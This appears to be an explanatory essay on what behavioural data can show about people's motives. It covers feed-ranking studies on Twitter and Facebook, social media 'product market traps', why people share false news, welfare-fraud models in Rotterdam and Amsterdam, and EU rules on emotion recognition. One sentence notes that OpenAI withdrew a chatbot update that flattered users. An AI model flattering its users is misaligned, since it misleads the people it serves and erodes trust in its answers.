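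Compared with tweets in the chronological feed, users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The scale ran from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", with 0 for "indifferent". If the standard deviation was about 0.8, the political gap is equivalent to 14 answers in 100 changing from "yes" to "indifferent".

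Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Time spent therefore agreed with stated preference for tweets in general but conflicted with it for political tweets, where the ranking selected much angrier ones. This finding is narrower than the common complaint that feeds give people what they hate.

The political gap may arise because people engage with posts to object to them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that the feed on X, formerly Twitter, amplified content at odds with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. Democrats often replied to such posts, and the algorithm may have learned from the replies to show them more of these posts. If so, the ranking treats disagreement as interest. The study did not test this mechanism causally.

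Stated preferences have faults too. People may say they don't want angry political tweets because that sounds better, and rating 20 tweets in a row is tiring. Milli and colleagues removed participants who failed attention checks, but the sample still came from a website for paid online tasks, and it was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

A further analysis suggests that participants were not just giving answers that made them look good. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, and the new feed contained less hostility. But most of the reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement-based feed, although people trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected those too.

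### Quick reactions and slower choices on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, carried out the Facebook audit that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. They suspected that people favour their own group more when they act quickly, and that algorithms trained on quick acts learn this as a preference. To test this, they compared Facebook's news feed with its friend suggestions. In a survey, 300 users reported deliberating more about adding friends than about reacting to posts, on all nine measures.

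For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens in video calls. Research staff noted the apparent race of the people who made the first 60 posts, and participants rated how much they wanted to see each post. The feed placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by other friends (95% range about 0.8 to 1.6). In the friend suggestions, which 436 of the participants saw, any same-race advantage was probably below 0.2 places.

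The participants' wishes and reactions also differed. Friends of the same race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts that participants most wanted to see, but 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to. For the first ten posts in the feed, the share was 50.5%. The figure for reactions comes from only 104 people. Users can also react only to posts that the feed shows them, so exposure explains some of the difference.

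Participants are unlikely to have hidden a racial preference on purpose, since the researchers asked 50 of them and none had guessed that the study was about race. A repeat in India with 200 users compared Hindus and Muslims and found an advantage of 1.11 places in the feed. The estimate for friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place, but the data could not rule out 0.84, so the contrast between the two algorithms is less certain in India.

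The audit is good evidence that Facebook's feed favoured users' own groups more than their stated wishes would explain, but weaker evidence that speed was the cause. For friend suggestions, the researchers asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted to add them, so the two halves adjusted for different things. The two algorithms also differ in other ways that outsiders cannot see.

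Agan and colleagues therefore tested speed directly. In one experiment, 981 people chose among films that strangers had apparently recommended, under randomly assigned names that suggested a race and gender. People with a fast countdown clock were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested their own group, compared with 1.4 points for people with plenty of time. Judging by the reported significance levels, this 1.7-point difference is about one and a half times its standard error. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the preference was 0.5 points with the clock and 0.8 without it, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

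The researchers also trained algorithms on these choices. In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured the user's own group more. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because an algorithm that learns a chance difference will repeat it for every user. Agan (2025) has since registered another online experiment on the question.

Agan and colleagues found that people's stated wishes on Facebook favoured their own race or religion less than the feed did. On Twitter, however, Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated wishes showed people fewer tweets from the other political side. They suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, not just by reflex. Similar clicks could therefore reflect a considered preference in politics but a quick reaction in matters of race.

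### Using a platform and wishing it did not exist

People give up nothing when they rate a post, but Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used money to test whether students value TikTok and Instagram. They also asked students to value a platform both if everyone else kept using it and if others at their university left too.

The researchers first found the smallest payment for which each student would give up an account for four weeks. Students gained nothing by exaggerating, because a computer picked the payment at random and anyone who had demanded more than that would receive no offer. Next, students named their price again, assuming that the researchers were also paying others at their university to leave. Finally, they chose whether everyone at the university, including themselves, would leave or stay. The researchers used further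 offers of money to measure how strongly students felt about this choice.

| Current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment to leave when others also have offers | $39 | $37 |
| Average value of everyone staying | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who put a negative value on everyone staying | 60% | 46% |
| Share who say they would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

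The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit on their own but would have paid $24 to have everyone quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a **product market trap**, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would also have paid to be rid of it. The same questions about map apps produced a clearly positive value, so the method does not classify every product as a trap.

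This matters for experiments such as Meta's test of Reels, which withheld a feature from some users while everyone else kept it. Such a test resembles the first row of the table. It can show that a person uses an app more when she has a feature that others also have, but not whether she is glad the feature exists.

The researchers never carried out a mass departure, because they did not recruit two thirds of the students at any university. Instagram users had put the chance of one at about 45%, so they took the choice fairly seriously. Students who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less, which suggests that doubt about whether it would happen did not create the result.

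Selection is a bigger concern. Bursztyn and colleagues report in their 2024 draft that only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users they approached agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, so the trap is smaller among all the Instagram users approached than in the main sample, but still large.

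The last two rows of the table also differ on which platform more users wanted to be rid of. It was TikTok when measured in money and Instagram when users were asked directly. The questions were different, since one was about a month without TikTok on campus and the other about a world without it, but the 27-point gap for TikTok is too large to ignore. The results support the claim that many student users would rather not have these platforms around, but they don't establish that most would.

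In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the same researchers, fear of missing out was the main reason users gave for staying, cited by 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users. The second row of the table allows a partial check. If people stay mainly to keep up with other students, an account should lose most of its value when those students leave. It lost only 29% on TikTok and 21% on Instagram. The fear may still be real, because not everyone would have accepted the payment to leave and students have friends elsewhere. But these users also seem to value something that does not depend on their classmates using the app. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest it could be news from outside, or the pleasure of being one of the few with access.

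### Why people share false news

Sharing is public, so people may share a story for reasons that would never make them click on it. Researchers disagree about why people share false news. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, attribute a meaningful portion of it to inattention, as Pennycook and colleagues did in 2021. They argue that people would rather share true stories but do not stop to think about accuracy. Osmundsen and colleagues (2021) point instead to partisan motives, such as the wish to damage the other side, and Ceylan and colleagues (2023) emphasise habit.

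Experiments on false claims about COVID-19 support the first explanation. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, people's decisions about what to share distinguished true headlines from false ones much less than their accuracy judgments did. In a second experiment, some participants first rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline. This nearly tripled their **sharing discernment**, the gap between their willingness to share true headlines and false ones.

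The first result fits all three explanations. Someone who shares out of habit doesn't consider whether a story is true, and a partisan may know that it is false and share it anyway. The second result is more informative, because a person who knowingly spreads a lie for her party has little reason to stop after rating an unrelated headline. But she might stop if the rating task made her think that the researchers disapproved of false news, and saying "I would share this" in an experiment has no real consequences.

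People can also keep sharing many false headlines even when the gap between true and false triples. If they would share 32% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, the gap is 2 points. If the figure for false headlines falls to 26%, the gap triples to 6 points, but people would still share about a quarter of false headlines.

*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* addresses the doubt that reminding people to think about accuracy might not work in other settings. Replication is good evidence that a result wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't show why the reminders work.

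Researchers can separate the explanations by asking some people to judge whether each headline is true just before they decide whether to share it. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people would share a false headline without being asked to judge it. In a similar group who judge it first, only 25 share it, of whom 15 mistakenly believe it and 10 share it deliberately, knowing that it is false. The drop from 40 to 25 represents people who would have shared it without thinking.

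This design could detect deliberate sharing, but it could not tell inattention from habit, because the extra question both makes an inattentive person think and interrupts a habitual one. To separate them, researchers could repeat the same reminder for several weeks. It should keep working on people who care about accuracy but forget about it, while strong habits should return once people learn to click past it. In their 2022 review, Pennycook and Rand list persistence and habituation among the questions that still need work.

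Partisans may share more false stories simply because they see more of them from the accounts they follow, so a link between partisanship and sharing isn't enough to establish a partisan motive. Researchers could test for one by showing people two versions of a false story that differ only in the party accused. They would also have to ask whether people believed the story, since a partisan may honestly find a scandal more plausible when it concerns the other side.

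*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites an analysis in which partisan motivation was the best single explanation of misinformation sharing. This is compatible with Pennycook and Rand's claim that inattention explains "a meaningful portion" of it, because the best single explanation can still leave much of the sharing unexplained. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of the sharing each cause explains, which is likely to differ between topics and countries.

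Other studies suggest reasons for sharing that the three explanations leave out. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* found that Chinese readers were more willing to share a false claim when they had misjudged it as true. In the paper's interpretation, this is consistent with inattention, but it fits mistaken belief at least as well, because these readers had just considered whether the claim was true. *Who shares fake news on social media?* separated deliberate from accidental sharing of false vaccine claims in sub-Saharan Africa. People in their forties were 11.1 percentage points more likely than those under 30 to share such claims. Deliberate sharing accounted for 4.7 points and accidental sharing for 6.4.

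*No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, who presumably care about accuracy more than most people, but 24% were still willing to share possible misinformation. When asked why they shared claims they were unsure of, 38% said they wanted a second opinion and 37% said the claim seemed interesting. A person who sends a friend a dubious story and asks "is this true?" is paying attention to accuracy, but she would appear in a log of shared links as a spreader of misinformation.

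These results suggest a mixture of inattention, error and deliberate sharing, but none of them shows how large each part is on a real platform. The experiments may also have missed the tiny group of users who share most of the links to false news. Experiments with ordinary participants could therefore show why most people occasionally share a false story but provide almost no evidence about why most false stories circulate.

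### Which evidence counts for most

The kinds of evidence differ in how many rival explanations they can eliminate. From weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A count of what people do | The claim that hardly anyone does it | Nearly every explanation of why they do it |
| People's own account of their reasons | Reasons that they sincerely reject | Reasons they don't know or won't admit, and careless answers |
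| The same pattern in another population and on another platform | Selection into one dataset and the effects of one layout | Habits and errors common to both |
| A random change in what people see | Differences between the people in each group, or in what they happened to see | Why the change had its effect |
| A costly choice between options on which the explanations disagree | Idle answers, and any motive that predicts the other choice | Motives that nobody thought to test |

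People's own accounts of their motives rank low as evidence because they are easy to distort, but they are sometimes the only relevant evidence. For example, click data can't show that someone shared a story to get a second opinion.

Combining sources is more useful than enlarging one of them. Suppose a motive has a 50% chance of being real. A test shows the expected pattern 90% of the time if the motive is real, and 30% of the time if it isn't, because of some artefact. A positive result makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Running the same test on ten times as many people from the same source adds almost nothing, because any artefact will still be there. A positive result from a second test, with the same error rates but an unrelated weakness, raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. A third such result raises them to 27 to 1, or 96%.

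The calculation depends on the weaknesses being unrelated, but they often overlap. The studies of Twitter, Facebook and student users all found gaps between what people do and what they say they want. But all three relied on volunteers willing to show researchers their accounts or reveal their usernames, who may be unusually unhappy with social media. All three also asked people to state their wishes, and only the student study attached real money to the answers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests. A platform could run a more independent test by offering a random sample of its users a setting that reduces political posts, and recording how many choose it and still have it on a month later.

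## Deciding what a claim about motives may be used for

Evidence that makes a motive 90% likely is good enough for some purposes and not for others, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. If a streaming service wrongly concludes that a viewer likes horror films, it shows her a row of films she doesn't want, but a city that wrongly concludes a man lied to get benefits may take away the money he lives on.

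Suppose that acting on a correct claim does an amount of good b, and acting on a wrong one does an amount of harm c. If p is the probability that the claim is correct, acting does more good than harm on average only when:

p > c / (b + c)

If a correct accusation does as much good as a false one does harm, acting on the claim is justified when the probability that it is true is above 50%. If a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability must be above 95%. People will disagree about the size of the benefit, b, and the harm, c, but the formula shows why the same evidence can justify a suggestion but not a penalty.

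| Use | What the claim must establish | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a dataset | What the recorded people did | Accurate counts, with the unit, the period and the missing groups stated |
| Designing a product | That a change will serve users better | A randomised trial that measures satisfaction as well as use, and a way to undo the change |
| Making a general claim about people | That many kinds of people share the motive | Results from several populations and platforms, and tests of the main rival explanations |
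| Acting against one person | That this person acted for this reason | Facts about the person's own conduct that rule out other explanations, and a chance to reply |

The order isn't strict, since a careless change to a chatbot that suicidal people use could do more harm than a small fine. But a company can usually withdraw a bad feature, as OpenAI did with an update that made its chatbot flatter users, while a general claim is harder to withdraw once other people have repeated it.

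Acting against one person also requires evidence about that person. If 30% of people like her have broken a rule, an official still doesn't know whether she has, let alone why. The reason matters in welfare cases, because fraud implies intent. A woman who reports a new flatmate late because she misread a letter has broken the same rule as one who hid the flatmate to keep her benefits, but only the second committed fraud.

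### Rotterdam's fraud scores

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a learned model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* later obtained the model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they tested it.

The model used 315 pieces of information to give each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some investigations only checked documents, but in others officials visited people's homes and reportedly searched their laundry and counted their toothbrushes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, hundreds of people lost their benefits.

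The model learned from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. Officials had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips and some in "theme" checks, such as a check of all the men in a single postcode. About half of the people in the training data had a recorded breach of the rules, compared with about 21% of those the city picked at random.

This mixture can create false differences between groups because the records, like those of drug arrests, partly reflect where officials looked. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women break a rule. If the city picks men at random but investigates women only after tips, and the tips are right 60% of the time, the recorded breach rate will be 20% for men and 60% for women. A model trained on these records will predict that women are three times as likely to break the rule. Nobody outside the city knows how far this happened in Rotterdam,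 because the city declined to say how it had selected each person.

Age affected the scores most, nearly three times as much as the next factor, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Even if the city had picked those 52 at random, they would be too few to give a reliable breach rate.

The fraud label was a bigger problem for any claim about motives. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023, republished from *WIRED*) reports that the data labelled both honest mistakes and deliberate deception as fraud. Rotterdam itself says many breaches happen because recipients must report small changes immediately, through a process that many of them do not understand.

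The model gave higher scores to people who spoke little Dutch. Braun and colleagues made two copies of the data, one in which everyone spoke Dutch poorly and one in which everyone spoke it well, and the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people in the first. If poor speakers of Dutch really did have more recorded breaches, confusion would explain this at least as well as dishonesty, because people who speak little Dutch are presumably more likely to misunderstand the rules.

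The model also used 54 variables based on caseworkers' judgments. One recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so a comment such as "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on a score as "shows no desire to achieve results".

These tests are strong evidence of what raised people's scores. They can't show whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the fraud labels. Some of the edited records may also describe very rare kinds of people, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler.

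According to Rotterdam's internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find breaches in 21% of cases, checking 1,000 people flagged by the model would find about 315 breaches, compared with 210 among 1,000 people chosen at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the city's figure is right. But about 685 of the 1,000 flagged people would have done nothing wrong, and if one breach in five were deliberate, only 63 would have committed fraud.

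With a 31.5% chance of finding a breach, acting is worthwhile only if the harm from a mistaken flag is less than half the benefit of a correct one. A letter asking people to check their details could meet that standard, but searching their laundry probably could not.

The city replied that it wanted to find changes quickly, so that people would not receive too much or too little money for long. That aim is reasonable and requires no claim about intent, so the label should not have been "fraud". Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021, and now considers the language variables an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. Pulitzer Center adds that the suspension followed criticism from external auditors, who found that residents could not tell whether the model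 had flagged them.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer system

Amsterdam began work on a more careful system, Smart Check, in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested for bias and let outsiders examine the model. Smart Check assessed new applications for benefits using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age.

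A high score from Amsterdam's model also had a more modest meaning, which was that an application was "investigation worthy", not that the applicant was a fraudster. This suits the decision to investigate better, because an official can look into an error without assuming a motive. However, the model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff could interpret the label differently, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

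The city first ran the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts check the ones it flagged. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Whether it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants in general depends on the measure, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show:

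| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who should not have been | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures favour Dutch applicants and the last favours non-Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second so that mistaken investigations would burden both groups equally.

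These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others counted as worth investigating. When such rates differ between groups, improving one measure of fairness tends to make another worse. The figures can't show whether the 13-point difference came from the applications themselves or from how staff judged them.

The city then reweighted its training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse among the remaining applications. In tests, this removed most of the gap between the two groups, though the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

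In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better than they were at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

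The model probably flagged too many people because over half of its training cases carried the "investigation worthy" label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports says a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance could account for part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher in relative terms, but the 3.3-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. A pilot of this size can therefore reveal a large bias, but it can't measure a modest one precisely.

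The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, although he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

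Stopping was sensible, because a model that finds no more errors than caseworkers do has little benefit to weigh against its risks. But it didn't make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

A council of welfare recipients and advocates had objected from the start, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, even if a model's flags found fraud five times as often as random checks, 85% of the flagged applications would not be fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. A mistake there would mean little more than an unnecessary letter.

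### Reading emotions from faces and voices

Some systems are meant to infer a feeling or an intention directly from a person's face, voice or movements. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) list uses such as monitoring pupils' attention, assessing job applicants, detecting depression and screening crowds.

The guidelines cite a well-known scientific objection, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. This review found that people do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. However, their expressions vary a great deal between cultures, between situations and even between people in the same situation. The EU's AI Act names three resulting weaknesses:

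- **Limited reliability:** the same emotion does not always produce the same expression.
- **Lack of specificity:** the same expression can come from different emotions, or from none.
- **Limited generalisability:** a link found in one group or setting may not hold in another.

The first two problems are serious even if a camera recognises every expression perfectly. Suppose a call-centre worker is angry during 50 of 1,000 calls and scowls in 15 of those 50. She also scowls in 95 of the other 950 calls because she is concentrating. Only 15 of her 110 scowls come from anger, so a system that reads every scowl as anger will misread 86% of them.

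Developers can reply that their systems can combine facial expressions with voice, posture or heart rate. Even a weak signal can help when mistakes do little harm. The Commission accepts that emotion recognition has benefits in medical care and cites work on autism by Rana el Kaliouby, Rosalind Picard and Simon Baron-Cohen. A device that tells an autistic employee that a colleague may be annoyed can be useful despite its errors, because she can ask the colleague, but the same guess in the colleague's personnel file could keep him from being promoted.

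The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on where the labels came from. If actors posed the expressions, the system may have learned only to recognise acting. If observers labelled photographs, a high score means only that the system agrees with the observers. Fatigue is easier to test, because researchers can compare the system's output with how slowly a driver reacts.

### What EU law prohibits

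Article 5 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. The second ban does not apply when the system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

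Both bans have applied since February 2025. The ban on workplace emotion recognition was a late addition, which the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not contain, as Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes. The Commission's guidelines explain where it draws the lines:

| Use | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger from their voices | Banned |
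| A call centre tracks its customers' anger from their voices | Not banned |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout or depression | Banned, and the medical exception does not apply |
| A system infers emotion from written text alone | Not banned, because text is not biometric data |
| A system warns a driver who is tired | Not banned, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Police predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, car and marital status | Banned |
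| A tax authority predicts tax crimes from traits such as dual nationality and number of children | Normally banned |
| An authority looks for irregularities in an administrative investigation | Not banned as crime prediction |

The first two rows involve the same technology and the same scientific doubts, but an employer has power over its staff, so a wrong inference can do them more harm. The safety exception is narrow for a similar reason, and covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud.

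Rotterdam's model resembles the tax example because it scored people on traits such as age and parenthood without prior suspicion. But the ban on crime prediction covers only criminal offences, and a city could argue that it was looking for administrative breaches. A court might disagree, because under the guidelines a country's own classification of an offence does not settle whether it is criminal. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

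By late 2026, Article 5 of the EU AI Act listed ten prohibited practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, added two of these, which apply from December 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices and Compliance Guide 2026*, those two concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they do not affect inferences about motives.

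Emotion recognition outside work and education counts as high-risk under the Act, so developers and users must meet extra requirements. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus had postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. A shop that reads its customers' emotions therefore doesn't have to meet them yet, though data protection and consumer law still apply.

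### A form for stating the claim

Many overbroad claims would be harmless if their writers said exactly what they had measured. A defensible claim about motives includes the population, behaviour, setting, period, proposed motive, alternatives tested and alternatives left open.

Even careful investigators can say too much. Braun and colleagues criticise Rotterdam for its fraud labels, but they also write that around 21% of people in the real world "have committed some kind of fraud". Elsewhere they use the more accurate phrase "some form of illegality". The form shows what the evidence supports:

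| Part | Rotterdam's 21% |
|---|---|
| Population | People on welfare in Rotterdam, from a random sample |
| Behaviour | A breach of the benefit rules that investigators recorded |
| Setting | City investigations, under a law that requires people to report changes |
| Period | Before the city suspended the model in 2021 |
| Proposed motive | Getting money they knew they had no right to |
| Alternatives tested | Tips and theme checks, which random selection rules out as the source of the figure |
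| Alternatives left open | Misunderstanding the rules, forgetting to report a change, mistakes on forms and errors by investigators |

The claim could then read: "Before 2021, Rotterdam's investigators found that about 21% of the welfare recipients they checked at random had broken the benefit rules. Some of these people may have meant to deceive the city, but the figure does not show how many, because it also includes misunderstandings and mistakes."

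That version could justify simpler forms or clearer letters, but not a claim that a fifth of recipients are cheats. The city could also test whether misunderstanding leads to breaches by sending a random half of recipients a short explanation of the reporting rules in their own language. If 12% of that half later had a breach, compared with 21% of the rest, misunderstanding might account for over 40% of breaches. The letter might also deter some people who had meant to cheat, so a third group should get a letter that warns of checks without explaining the rules.
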